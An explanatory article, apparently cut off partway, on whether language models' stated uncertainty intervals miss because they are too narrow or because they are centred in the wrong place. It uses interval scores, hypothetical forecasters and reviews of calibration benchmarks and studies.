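# Are the uncertainty intervals that language models state too narrow, or in the wrong place?

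## Two ways an interval can miss, and how to tell them apart

An interval forecast gives a lower and an upper bound, with a stated probability that the true value lies between them. For example, a weather forecaster might say there is a 90% probability that tomorrow's high will fall between 15 and 21 °C. Language models also state such ranges when asked. Like the ranges people give, their 90% ranges usually contain the true value less than 90% of the time.

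An interval can miss because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. In the forecast of 15 to 21 °C, 18 °C may be a sound best guess with too narrow a range around it. Or the range may be wide enough, but the guess is too low because the weather station sits in a shady valley that is colder than the city. Counting how often the forecaster's ranges contain the true temperature doesn't distinguish these problems, because the count is low in both cases. Widening the ranges fixes the first problem, while the second requires a better guess.

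### Coverage and the interval score

Forecasters call the stated probability the nominal level. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If someone gives a hundred 90% intervals and 59 of them contain the true value, the nominal level is 90% and the coverage is 59%. Coverage can only be measured over a set of forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals miss about one time in ten.

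A quantile forecast is a single value that the truth should fall below with a stated probability. The 5% and 95% quantiles enclose the central 90% interval. "Central" means that the truth should fall below the range 5% of the time and above it 5% of the time, which a count of hits doesn't check. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, include this requirement in their definition of a calibrated interval. Under their definition, a forecaster whose misses all lie above the range is miscalibrated, even at exactly 90% coverage. They also regard coverage over a whole set of forecasts as a weak check, because errors in different circumstances can cancel. For example, a forecaster who announced −100 to 100 °C on nine days and 70 to 71 °C on the tenth would reach 90% coverage without knowing anything about the weather.

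To compare forecasters, statisticians therefore use the interval score, also known as the Winkler score. For a lower bound l, an upper bound u, a true value y and a nominal level of 1 − α, it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)

and lower is better. The opening term is the width. The other two are penalties, and both are zero when the truth lies inside the interval. At a nominal level of 90%, α is 0.1 and the multiplier 2/α is 20, so each degree by which the truth escapes the range costs as much as 20 degrees of width.

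The psychologists McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and informativeness with a house sale. One person estimates that the house will sell for $480,000 to $520,000, another says $200,000 to $800,000, and it sells for $525,000. Only the wide estimate contains the sale price, but they suggest many people would still prefer the narrow one because it is so much more informative. If both are 90% intervals, the narrow estimate also has the better interval score, where lower is better. It scores 40,000 for its width plus 20 × 5,000 for its miss, or 140,000, against 600,000 for the wide one. If the house had sold for more than $548,000, the wide estimate would have scored better.

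With a multiplier of 20, a forecaster gets the lowest score on average by stating her honest 5% and 95% quantiles. Suppose she raises her upper bound by a small step. This adds the step to her score on every question, and subtracts 20 times the step on questions where the truth lies above the bound. The two effects balance when the truth lies above the bound one time in 20, which happens at the 95% quantile. The same reasoning puts the lower bound at the 5% quantile.

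In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) suggest showing the width and the two penalties separately, because a large difference between the penalties can reveal a systematic bias. Their example also shows that coverage closer to the nominal level doesn't guarantee a better score. They compared two statistical models that forecast influenza one week ahead during the 2016/17 season, each with 80% intervals of similar average width. One model's intervals covered 88% of the outcomes and the other's covered all of them. The model with 88% coverage scored worse because its misses brought penalties that the other model avoided.

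### Overestimation and overprecision in people

Psychologists had separated a wrong centre from a narrow range well before anyone asked a language model for either. In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the research literature on overconfidence and found that the one word covered different things. About 64% of the empirical studies looked at overestimation, the belief that one has done better than one has. About 31% looked at overprecision, which is too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. (The remainder concerned people who think themselves better than others, a matter with no bearing on intervals.)

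Their definitions start from the range of scores a person thinks she could have got on a quiz, with a probability for each. She overestimates herself if the mean of that distribution is above her actual score. She is overprecise if the distribution is narrower than the facts justify. A person can make one error without the other, and can even be overprecise while underestimating herself. Suppose a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 out of 10, but 20 of them scored above 5. The hundred students are overprecise as a group, and the 20 who scored above 5 underestimated themselves.

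Much of the evidence for overprecision comes from asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Some ways of asking reduce the problem, but none that they review produces ranges that are too wide. Overestimation is much less stable. People overestimate their scores on hard quizzes and underestimate them on easy ones, which Moore and Healy trace to ordinary inference from poor evidence. A student leaving a quiz has only a rough sense of how she did, so she guesses a score between the one she expected beforehand and the one that rough sense suggests. If she expected 5 out of 10, she will on average guess less than 9 when she scored 9 and more than 2 when she scored 2.

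Low coverage alone does not prove that people's intervals are too narrow for their knowledge. Psychologists tested this by comparing the width of people's intervals with the size of their errors, and found that width was the main problem: some intervals were only 40% as wide as good calibration required. That figure fits the low coverage rather well. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval at 40% of its proper width will cover the true value 49% of the time. Uneven widths also lower coverage, even when the average width is right. If someone's 90% intervals are half the proper width on half the questions and one and a half times the proper width on the rest, they will cover only 79% of the true values.

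McKenzie and colleagues found that experts and novices can have similar coverage even when their intervals differ in both width and location. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions, half about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. They recorded each interval's width and the distance from its midpoint to the truth. On questions with percentages for answers, coverage was 44% for experts and 41% for novices, a difference too small to be reliable. The experts' midpoints were closer to the truth, but their intervals were also narrower, by about enough to cancel the advantage. On questions about raw quantities, experts did not narrow their intervals in this way, and their coverage was somewhat higher than the novices', at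 43% against 36%. Other students, asked to predict the results for the percentage questions, expected experts to reach about 75%.

Experts use their better knowledge to give narrower ranges rather than to capture the right answer more often, possibly because people want their answers to be useful as well as right. In a LessWrong discussion under the post *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, one commenter notes that under both this explanation and the charge of irrationality, people give ranges narrower than their genuine 90% intervals. If so, the problem is partly in what people choose to report, and they may know more about their own uncertainty than their ranges show.

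A question that has only a right or a wrong answer cannot separate the two faults. Suppose a person is asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then states how sure she is of her answer. If she is too sure, she has overrated both her performance on that item and the precision of her knowledge, and the one number reflects both errors. Moore and Healy report that roughly 74% of the studies of overestimation use this design. They recommend asking people about their score over a whole set of items instead, because a belief about a score has both a centre and a width.

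Quizzes are a special case, so this section uses two terms that apply to any quantity. An interval has a width error when its width does not match the typical size of the forecaster's errors. It has a location error when its centre is above or below the true value.

### The same coverage from opposite faults

Imagine two weather forecasters, Anna and Boris. Each names a best guess for the daily high and then states a 90% interval that reaches 1.645 °C above and below it. That half-width is correct for someone whose errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1 °C. (An error here is the true value minus the centre of the interval, so a positive error means that the guess was too low.)

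Anna's guesses are right on average, but her errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C. Her range extends only 0.82 standard deviations in each direction, so it contains the true temperature on about 59% of days. The true temperature falls below the range on 20.5% of days and above it on another 20.5%.

Boris's errors have the standard deviation he assumes, 1 °C, but his guesses are on average 1.42 °C too low. The top of his range is therefore only 0.225 °C above where the true temperature falls on average, while the bottom is 3.065 °C below that point. The true temperature is above his range on 41% of days and below it on about one day in a thousand, so his coverage is also about 59%.

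So a pure width error and a pure location error have produced the same coverage, and you can't tell from the two hit rates alone which forecaster has which problem. The same is true of published measurements. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) applied the psychologists' term "overprecision" to language models and measured calibration by the share of hits, which would be equally low for a model with Boris's fault.

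Widening the intervals restores 90% coverage for both forecasters. Anna has to double her half-width to 3.29 °C, after which 5% of truths fall above her range and 5% below, so her intervals need no further correction. Boris needs a half-width of 2.70 °C, but his centres are still too low, and practically all of his remaining misses lie above the range. His range is now 5.4 °C wide, but 3.3 °C would be enough if he added 1.42 °C to each guess. His original intervals have an average interval score of 9.2, where lower is better. Widening them reduces the score to 6.4, and no other width around the same centres does better. Moving the centres and keeping the original width reduces it to 4.1.

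*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, gives an everyday example of widening. The writer first guesses that the American football player Tom Brady threw for between 20,000 and 100,000 yards in his professional career. Since people's ranges tend to be too narrow, the writer takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 45,000, and stretches the range around it by a factor of 1.5 on that scale, to between 13,000 and 150,000. This leaves the centre unchanged, so the method suits a forecaster like Anna. The actual total, 89,214, was already inside the original range but about twice the centre. Only a longer record could show whether the writer's guesses generally run low.

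### When the shift changes sign

Boris's fault is easy to remove because it is the same every day. Statisticians would call it a bias. A more exact term here is shared bias, meaning a location error that has the same direction across a class of questions. Someone with a record of past errors can estimate this bias and subtract it.

A third forecaster, Clara, like Boris, misplaces the centre of her interval by 1.42 °C every day, but hers is too low on half the days and too high on the other half, in no discernible order. Her coverage is again about 59%, but her misses divide evenly between the two sides and her errors average zero, so her record looks much like Anna's. Clara's error is a question-specific shift, a location error whose direction varies unpredictably from question to question.

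Widening the range is the right repair for Clara, even though her centre is misplaced. When she says 18 °C, someone who knows her record can expect the truth to scatter around either 16.6 or 19.4 °C but can't tell which, so the range has to allow for both. A half-width of 2.70 °C does this, leaving 5% of the truths above the range and 5% below. Its average score is 6.4, the lowest possible for any interval based on the same information.

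Clara's errors could even have the same distribution as Anna's. Suppose that Clara's shifts, instead of always being 1.42 °C in size, follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.73 °C. Adding the ordinary scatter of 1 °C gives normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the same as Anna's. Because each day has only one true temperature, no number of past forecasts could show whether Anna's guesses are noisy or the centres of her intervals shift from day to day. If nothing predicts the shift, "too narrow" and "in the wrong place" are two descriptions of the same errors.

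Clara can use narrower intervals if something predicts the sign of her shift. If she runs low on sunny days and high on cloudy ones, for example, she has two shared biases that happened to cancel, and correcting for each kind of day lets her return to a half-width of 1.645 °C and a score of 4.1. A weaker clue helps less. In the version with normal shifts, if some feature of the day accounts for half of the shifts' variance, the standard deviation of the remaining error falls from 2 to 1.58 °C, and the half-width she needs falls from 3.29 to 2.60 °C.

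The students in Moore and Healy's account guess too high after a hard quiz and too low after an easy one. Over a mixed set of quizzes their errors can cancel, even though the difficulty of each quiz predicts the direction of the error. Similarly, in weather forecasting, *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that conditional bias, meaning a bias that depends on the circumstances, can also produce misses on both sides, a pattern that forecasters commonly take as evidence of too little spread.

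Allen and colleagues formalize this. They call an interval auto-calibrated if its bounds are the correct quantiles of the outcomes across all the occasions on which the forecaster states that interval. They measure miscalibration by how far the average score would fall if someone replaced each interval with the best one obtainable from the stated bounds alone. Boris and Clara start from the same score, but his would fall by 5.1 points and hers by 2.9, provided that her bounds don't indicate the direction of her error. Knowing that direction each morning would lower her score by the other 2.2 points.

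### Four diagnostic tests

Each of the following checks separates at least two of the three forecasters. The table gives the results that a long record would produce.

| | Anna: errors twice the assumed spread | Boris: always 1.42 °C too low | Clara: 1.42 °C off, sign unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 90% interval | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Truths below / above the interval | 20.5% / 20.5% | 0.1% / 41% | 20.6% / 20.6% |
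| Average signed error | 0 | +1.42 °C | 0 |
| Typical error divided by the spread that the width implies | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Coverage after removing the average error only | 59% | 90% | 59% |
| Coverage after matching only the width to the scatter of errors | 90% | 59% | 92% |

**The side on which truths fall.** This test needs the least data, only the two bounds and whether the truth for each question came out below, inside or above them. A modest number of misses can be enough, because if misses were equally likely on either side, ten of them would all land on the same side only about once in 500 trials. This assumes the questions are independent, but ten days from a single heat wave are closer to one observation than to ten. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* therefore calls for samples far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. An even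 split rules out a large bias over the whole set, but there could still be a bias that changes sign between kinds of question, so the count is worth repeating within each kind.

Calculating the **average signed error** requires the true values and a centre for every interval. McKenzie and colleagues used the midpoint, arguing that people's best guesses and median estimates lead to similar results, though they noted that this might not hold near a natural boundary such as zero, where ranges become lopsided. The centre also depends on the scale. The ordinary midpoint of the range for Tom Brady is 60,000 yards, a third higher than the logarithmic one. For questions in different units, an analyst can divide each error by the half-width of its interval before averaging. The uncertainty of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so for Boris, with a standard deviation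 of 1 °C, 25 independent days would be enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.2 °C.

**Width against typical error.** This test compares the spread of errors that an interval implies with the errors that occurred. A 90% interval with half-width 1.645, for example, implies errors with a standard deviation of 1. The test uses the same data as the average signed error. The table measures typical error by the root mean square, which a few very large misses can dominate. The median absolute error is less sensitive to such misses. For normal errors without bias, the half-width of a 90% interval should be about 2.4 times that median.

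Boris's ranges appear far too narrow for his errors in the table because those errors include a large bias. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance around that average. For Boris, this is 2.02 + 1 = 3.02, so two thirds of the total is bias. If an analyst subtracts the average error before making the comparison, his width will be exactly right, while Anna's and Clara's ratios will not change.

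The remaining test, the counterfactual repair, changes one thing at a time and recomputes coverage. We first shift the intervals to remove the average error, keeping their widths. Then we return to the original intervals and rescale their widths to fit the scatter of errors around their average, keeping the centres. Whichever change restores coverage identifies the fault. We don't just widen the intervals until coverage reaches 90%, because that would work for everybody and so couldn't identify the fault. Clara's coverage ends slightly above 90% after rescaling because her errors do not quite follow a normal distribution.

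*Sensitivity of Ensemble Forecast Verification to Model Bias* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning to a real forecasting system. Weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and its spread corresponds to the width of an interval. In a good ensemble, the spread about equals the typical error of the average forecast. By that standard, the 15-run Chinese regional ensemble in the study seemed far too narrow. In July 2016, its three-day forecasts of temperature about five and a half kilometres up had a typical error of 1.8 °C but a spread of only 0.95 °C.

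But all the runs were too warm, nearly everywhere over China. The researchers estimated the bias at each point on the map and each forecast horizon from a running average of errors, which they started two months before the test month. They then subtracted this bias from the forecasts. The spread hardly changed, but the ratio of typical error to spread fell from between 1.4 and 1.9, depending on the horizon, to between 1.0 and 1.3. Wang and colleagues argue from this that developers should work on the model's bias and should not be expected to inflate the spread. The correction worked because the bias was stable over weeks and large enough to estimate, much like Boris's.

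The test needs more data than the others. The analyst needs a class of questions that plausibly share a bias, past questions from that class to estimate the correction, and separate questions on which to recompute coverage. Without that separation, an analyst could give every question its own correction and make any forecaster look perfect in hindsight. Even when the average ratio is good, the widths can be wrong in individual cases. In the Chinese system, the correlation across the map between spread and typical error three days ahead rose only from 0.31 to 0.35 after the correction. The ensemble's overall spread was about right, but it was still a poor guide to where the large errors would occur.

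## The case that intervals are too narrow

The simplest explanation for language models' low coverage is that their ranges are in roughly the right place but too narrow, like those of Anna, whose guesses were right on average but whose ranges were half as wide as her errors required. In support of this explanation, width was the main fault when psychologists studied people's ranges, and nearly every model that researchers have tested has coverage below the nominal level. If the explanation is right, the fix is also easy, because a developer can keep the model's estimates and widen the ranges around them.

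### Estimates in powers of ten

A Fermi question asks for a rough estimate of something that nobody is likely to have looked up, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. For *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) compiled FermiEval, a set of a thousand such questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Answers are given as whole-number exponents of ten, so the answer to the Pennsylvania question is 13, for about 10¹³ pennies. The researchers used half of the questions to fit corrections and tested the models on the other half. The models were small and cheap, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the best current models are much more capable.

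The prompt specified a confidence level of 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%, and the model had to answer with two whole numbers, the powers of ten at each end of its range. At the 99% level, the intervals contained the true answer only about 65% of the time on average. That rate was about the same at all four levels.

Epstein and colleagues offer a theory of why this happens, which they call the perception tunnel. They assume that a model's knowledge about a question amounts to a probability distribution, where F(x) is the probability that the answer is x or less, and that true answers behave like random draws from this distribution. In any one response, according to the theory, the model has access to only a slice of the distribution and treats it as the whole. The slice contains a share β of the total probability and runs from quantile I to quantile I + β, where I is equally likely to be anywhere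 between 0 and 1 − β.

The consequence for coverage takes only a few lines. At a nominal level of 1 − α, the model states the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of its slice as the bounds L and U. Since the slice contains only β of the probability, those bounds sit at these quantiles of the full belief:

F(L) = I + β × α/2

F(U) = I + β × (1 − α/2)

The probability between them is the difference, in which I cancels:

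F(U) − F(L) = β × (1 − α)

So coverage is β times the nominal level, wherever the slice falls. (One line of the paper's appendix divides by β here instead of multiplying, which must be a mistake, because the result would be a probability above 1.) As the nominal level approaches 100%, coverage approaches β, so Epstein and colleagues suggest reading β off that plateau.

They report coverage at three levels for GPT-4o-mini, which is enough for a rough test. The last column uses β = 0.654, the single value that best fits the three figures.

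| Nominal level | Observed coverage | β implied by this row | Coverage predicted with β = 0.654 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 0.70 | 59% |
| 95% | 59% | 0.62 | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 0.65 | 65% |

With 500 questions, each observed figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the tunnel theory fits tolerably. But a flat 62% at every level fits slightly better, as we would expect if the requested level had no effect on the model's intervals. The three levels are too close together to distinguish these explanations. A nominal level of 50% would distinguish them, because the tunnel theory predicts coverage of about 33% there, while coverage would stay at about 62% if the requested level had no effect.

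The tunnel shifts intervals as well as narrowing them, though it is usually cited to explain narrowness. Suppose a belief follows a normal distribution, the nominal level is 99% and β is 0.65. The central 99% interval would reach 2.58 standard deviations to either side of the centre. If the slice falls in the middle of the belief, the stated interval reaches only 0.92 standard deviations each way. If the slice falls at the low end, the interval runs from 2.72 standard deviations below the centre to 0.38 above it. So under the theory every interval has the wrong width, and almost always it is also shifted by an amount that depends on the question. The models would resemble Clara, whose ranges were too low on some days and too high on others, as much as Anna.

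This suggests a remedy beyond stretching the intervals, which is to ask the same question many times and combine the bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that the α/2 quantile of all the lower bounds and the 1 − α/2 quantile of all the upper bounds converge on the bounds of the full belief, even when β is unknown. The same idea can also be tested, since the two bounds should move up and down together from one response to the next. Epstein and colleagues report no such experiment. They did design a related method that samples many answers to each question, but dropped it because of the cost.

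They suggest that a tunnel might come from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. To estimate the weight of all the ants on Earth, for example, a model has to settle on a number of ants and a weight for each. Once it has written those down, few answers remain plausible, even though another attempt might have started from different assumptions and reached a very different answer. Mathematically, the spread of answers across all possible lines of reasoning (which they measure by entropy) can't be smaller than the average spread within one, but they don't measure how large the difference is in practice.

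The theory assumes that the underlying belief is sound, and FermiEval gives some reason to doubt it. At the 99% level, GPT-4o-mini's average interval score was 238. The score multiplies the distance of each miss by 200 at that level, so even very wide intervals would contribute little to it. If the score is in powers of ten, as the answers are, the truth lay outside the interval by an average of about 1.2 powers of ten over all questions. Only 36% of the questions were misses, so the average miss was a little over three powers of ten, or more than a thousand times beyond the nearer bound. A few absurd answers could dominate that average, since the true answers range as high as 10¹⁰⁰. Still, if the estimates were serviceable and the ranges only somewhat narrow, most misses would be small.

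### Forecasts by larger models

Stronger models' intervals also contain too few outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game that researchers can replay many times from the same position. The models' 90% intervals contained only 22–77% of the outcomes. The paper notes that this can result from intervals being in the wrong place as well as from their being too narrow.

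*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the largest test on real events. It contains 1,000 questions generated from news articles, with answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. One question is about the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025 (117.6 million ounces). In the main setting, models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. The intervals were supposed to contain the true answer 90% of the time, but none of the 11 models reached that rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%.

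Several of Qin and Andriushchenko's results fit the idea of excessive precision. When they asked three of the models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, all three widened their ranges too little as the level rose, so the shortfall in coverage grew. (A tunnel would also produce a growing shortfall. With a β of 0.8, it would go from 16 points at the 80% level to 19 at the 95% level.) Models also seem to search more on harder questions without widening their intervals enough. Coverage was about 86% on questions where a model stopped after one round of searching and 65% where it went on to five. Qin and Andriushchenko think the extra searching reflects difficulty rather than causing worse forecasts, which seems right.

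They also compared the width of each interval with the distance from its midpoint to the true value, and found that every model tended to give wider intervals where its error was larger. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because they divided both quantities by the true value. When the true value is unexpectedly small, relative width and relative error both increase, even if the model's interval did not reflect the difficulty of the question.

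Coverage fell steadily as the quantities grew. For answers between 1 and 10, most models covered more than 80%. For answers above 100,000, most covered less than 65%, and several covered less than half. The main reason may well be that models don't widen their ranges enough for large numbers. But coverage would fall somewhat in the group with the largest answers even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, because Qin and Andriushchenko sorted the questions by the true answer, which nobody knew at the time of the forecast. That group will include a disproportionate number of questions where the outcome was surprisingly high.

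A more serious complication is that some models appear to give wide intervals that still miss. Qin and Andriushchenko point to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which covered 68% of the answers and had a relatively poor interval score. They infer that its intervals were wide. The score can't establish this, because a model that misses about a third of the time could score poorly from the penalties for misses alone.

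*Predictive Credit* (2026) reports that a model's 80% intervals for the results of machine-learning experiments covered only 46–54% of outcomes, depending on how much background the model received. The fullest background made the intervals about 21% wider on average. For a forecaster with sound estimates but ranges so narrow that they cover only 50% of outcomes, widening every range by 21% would raise coverage to about 58%. Instead, coverage changed by −2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6 to +2. The extra width may have gone to questions that didn't need it, or the background may have moved the centres as well, but the result isn't what one would expect if narrow ranges around sound estimates were the whole problem.

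### When the model states a whole distribution

A full probability distribution gives more information than the two numbers of an interval, because it has a centre, a spread and a shape, and a researcher can check where the true value falls within it. Statisticians call a distribution a prior when it expresses what someone believes before seeing the data.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025; cited in some later papers as Marzoev and colleagues) asked language models for priors on 178 statistics about salaries, company finance and the health of Americans. They computed the true values from three datasets, and combined conditions at random to avoid numbers that a model might have memorised. One statistic, for example, is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and o4-mini,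 gave each prior as a type of distribution with set parameters.

The centres were modestly useful. Renda and colleagues compared them with estimates from five randomly chosen records, such as five patients or five job advertisements, and found the models' priors about as useful as those estimates. The centre of o4-mini's prior was closer to the truth than the five-record estimate on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the salary questions.

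Whether the models' distributions were too narrow depended on the subject. If a normal distribution is well calibrated, 80% of true values fall within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre. On company finance, even the best models needed three standard deviations to include 80%, so their distributions were less than half as wide as they should have been. These models were also overconfident on health, but they were underconfident on salaries, where wider ranges would have made their calibration worse.

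This comparison doesn't show whether the spread is too narrow or the centre is misplaced, but Renda and colleagues also counted how many true values fell in each quarter of the stated distributions. On finance, too many fell in both the lowest and the highest quarter, which is Anna's pattern (and Clara's). But too many fell in the lowest quarter in all three subjects, so the models tended to overestimate. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes these priors as "often inaccurate and overconfident", and the counts support both descriptions.

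A smaller study more directly supports the claim that the intervals are too narrow, because the models also produced a wider alternative. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked three models how strongly factors such as age and cholesterol affect the risk of heart disease, and what determines the strength of concrete. The models got the direction of every effect right. Each produced two sets of priors, a narrower one based on domain knowledge and a wider, more cautious one. For heart disease, each assigned more confidence to the narrower set, at 60% or 65%.

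In the heart disease data, that confidence was misplaced for two of the three models. Riegler and colleagues measured how far each prior was from the estimate based on the data alone, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a prior for ruling out what the data support. For Claude Opus, the average divergence was 2.15 with the narrower set and 1.07 with the wider one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the averages were 4.04 and 1.55. The small ChatGPT model did worse with its wider set, which was so wide, and so firmly centred on no effect, that it discarded the model's useful information.

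The average for Claude combines three variables where widening the priors helped (age, sex and maximum heart rate) with three where it hurt (blood pressure, cholesterol and a measurement from the electrocardiogram). In the second group, the narrower priors had already agreed well with the data. The overconfident priors were also centered on poor estimates. All three models expected age to matter much more than it did in this dataset and underestimated the difference between men and women. Six variables from one set of patients are too little evidence to tell whether this is a general tendency.

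### Intervals that agents compute from data

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the two faults. The researchers tested AI agents, meaning language models that can write and run code, on invented data-analysis problems. Each problem has a story, for example about irrigation and soil erosion, and a table of data generated by hidden equations. The agent might have to estimate how much irrigating a field changes the rate of erosion and give a 95% interval for the effect. The researchers know the true effect because they wrote the equations.

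Twelve agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, attempted two sets of such problems three times each. They produced 2,231 usable intervals for various effects, and only 39% contained the true value. Leban and colleagues classed 72.5% of the 1,358 misses as centred but too narrow, and 27.3% as having a shifted point, meaning the agent's estimate was itself far from the true value. The other three had acceptable estimates but were off-centre around them. Leban and colleagues conclude that the typical miss combines a correct estimate with overconfidence.

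The proportions depended on the quality of the data. In many problems, the researchers hid some variables behind noisy measurements and gave the true values for only a small part of the table. With clean data, coverage was 79%, and all 15 misses were in the "too narrow" class. If the errors were normal and unbiased, 79% coverage would mean the intervals were about 64% of their proper width. Under the worst measurement noise, coverage fell to 29% and the share of misses with a shifted point rose to 39%, but most misses were still in the "too narrow" class.

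This result depends on a generous definition of "centred", so it supports narrowness less strongly than it first appears to. An interval counts as centred if both the agent's estimate and the interval's midpoint have a relative error of no more than 0.25. The intervals in this class had a median width of only 0.054 on a similarly normalised scale, or a half-width of 0.027. An interval of that width could have its midpoint nine half-widths from the truth and still count as centred.

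Most were not that far off. Leban and colleagues also calculated how much each interval would have had to grow, around the same centre, to reach the true value. The median factor for the "too narrow" class was 2.7, so the true value typically lay 2.7 half-widths from the centre. The half-width of a 95% interval is normally 1.96 standard errors, which puts the true value about 5.3 of the agent's claimed standard errors away. Either the standard errors were far too small or the estimate was biased. The classification doesn't distinguish between these, because it depends only on whether the error was small relative to the tolerance.

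*CausalDS* defines relative error in a way that makes the tolerance even looser. When scoring estimates, it divides the error by one plus the size of the true effect, whereas the usual definition divides by the size of the true effect alone. In one example from Leban and colleagues, the true effect is −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". They report a relative error of about 0.09 and class the case as an acceptable estimate with a bad interval. By the usual definition, the relative error is 0.86. With a tolerance of 0.25 on their scale, any estimate from −0.40 to +0.16 would have passed, including zero and some values with the wrong sign.

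All eight leading models missed the true value on this problem in all three runs, and all gave the same estimate, which was too close to zero. The cause is a well-known statistical effect in which noise in the measurement of a variable weakens its apparent relationship with other variables. The intervals were therefore in the wrong place, in an identifiable direction. An agent should correct for the noise rather than only widen the range, because a range more than three times as wide would have included the true value but kept the wrong centre.

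Leban and colleagues don't report the direction of the errors, so it is unknown how many of the 984 misses in the class are like this one. Repeating the test on the same data wouldn't answer this either. The agents' estimates hardly changed between runs, but an unbiased method would also give the same answer, with the same chance error, each time it was applied to the same table. Generating many tables from the same hidden equations would help. The average error over those tables would be the bias, and the scatter around that average would show how wide the intervals ought to be. This should be feasible, since the benchmark creates its own data.

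The result may also not apply to the ranges that models state from memory, because these agents calculated their intervals. In 95% of the leading models' failures on numerical tasks, the agent used a bootstrap (which re-estimates the effect on random resamples of the table's rows), a standard-error formula, or both. Successful attempts used these standard methods about as often. Both methods measure only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of rows. They assume that the chosen analysis is right, so a human analyst who followed the same steps would get an equally narrow interval.

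In another problem, where the true effect was 0.42, reasonable-looking ways of adjusting for a confounding variable gave estimates from 0.11 to 0.82. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs. This looks like the perception tunnel. In each run, the model commits to one analysis and reports the uncertainty within it, while most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of analysis. Leban and colleagues class such misses as shifted points. But if nothing in the data indicates which analysis is right, the honest response is a wider interval, as it was for Clara.

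### Which checks the studies made

The previous section described four checks that can distinguish a narrow range from a misplaced one. The studies of intervals and distributions used only some of them.

| | Side on which truths fell | Average signed error | Width against size of error | Coverage after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Only within the interval score | After widening only |
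| Qin and Andriushchenko | Not reported | Not reported | Width compared with midpoint error | Not tested |
| Renda and colleagues | Too many in the lowest quarter | Not reported | Distance from centre in stated standard deviations | Not tested |
| Leban and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Widening that each miss needed | Not tested |

*FermiEval* therefore supports narrowness mainly through its theory, and *QuantSightBench* does so mainly through signs that models don't widen their ranges enough when they should. The support from *CausalDS* is strongest where the data were clean, but it rests on only 15 misses. *OpenEstimate*, the only study in the table that checked which side the true values fell on, found that models tended to overestimate in every subject. None of the four studies removed the average error, kept the widths the same and recounted the misses. They show that the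 ranges are usually too small for the errors the models make, but this was also true of Boris, whose only fault was guessing 1.42 °C too low.

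## The case that intervals are in the wrong place

Boris's ranges contained the true temperature no more often than Anna's, but he corrected the problem by adding 1.42 °C to every guess. Language models may be more like Boris than Anna. On this view, a model's estimates within a subject, such as health statistics or the course of epidemics, are consistently too high or consistently too low. Improving the width of the intervals would not correct the main error, which is in the middle estimate that many people will use without looking at the bounds.

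If the intervals are in the wrong place, the true values they miss should fall mostly on one side of them. A correction learned from some questions in a subject should also improve the answers to other questions in that subject.

### Health estimates that run low

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics and give a 95% interval for each. The questions came in equal numbers from a personality survey, the US government's health survey, an international database on conditions such as obesity and high blood pressure, and the job site Glassdoor. One question was what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it.

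On the US health questions, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Suppose a model estimates that 18% of people have some condition, with a range of 14% to 22%, and the true figure is 40.3%. The range would have to be more than five times as wide to include the true figure without moving its centre, and it would then run from −4.3% to 40.3%. Moving the centre up by 22 points would include the true figure without widening the range.

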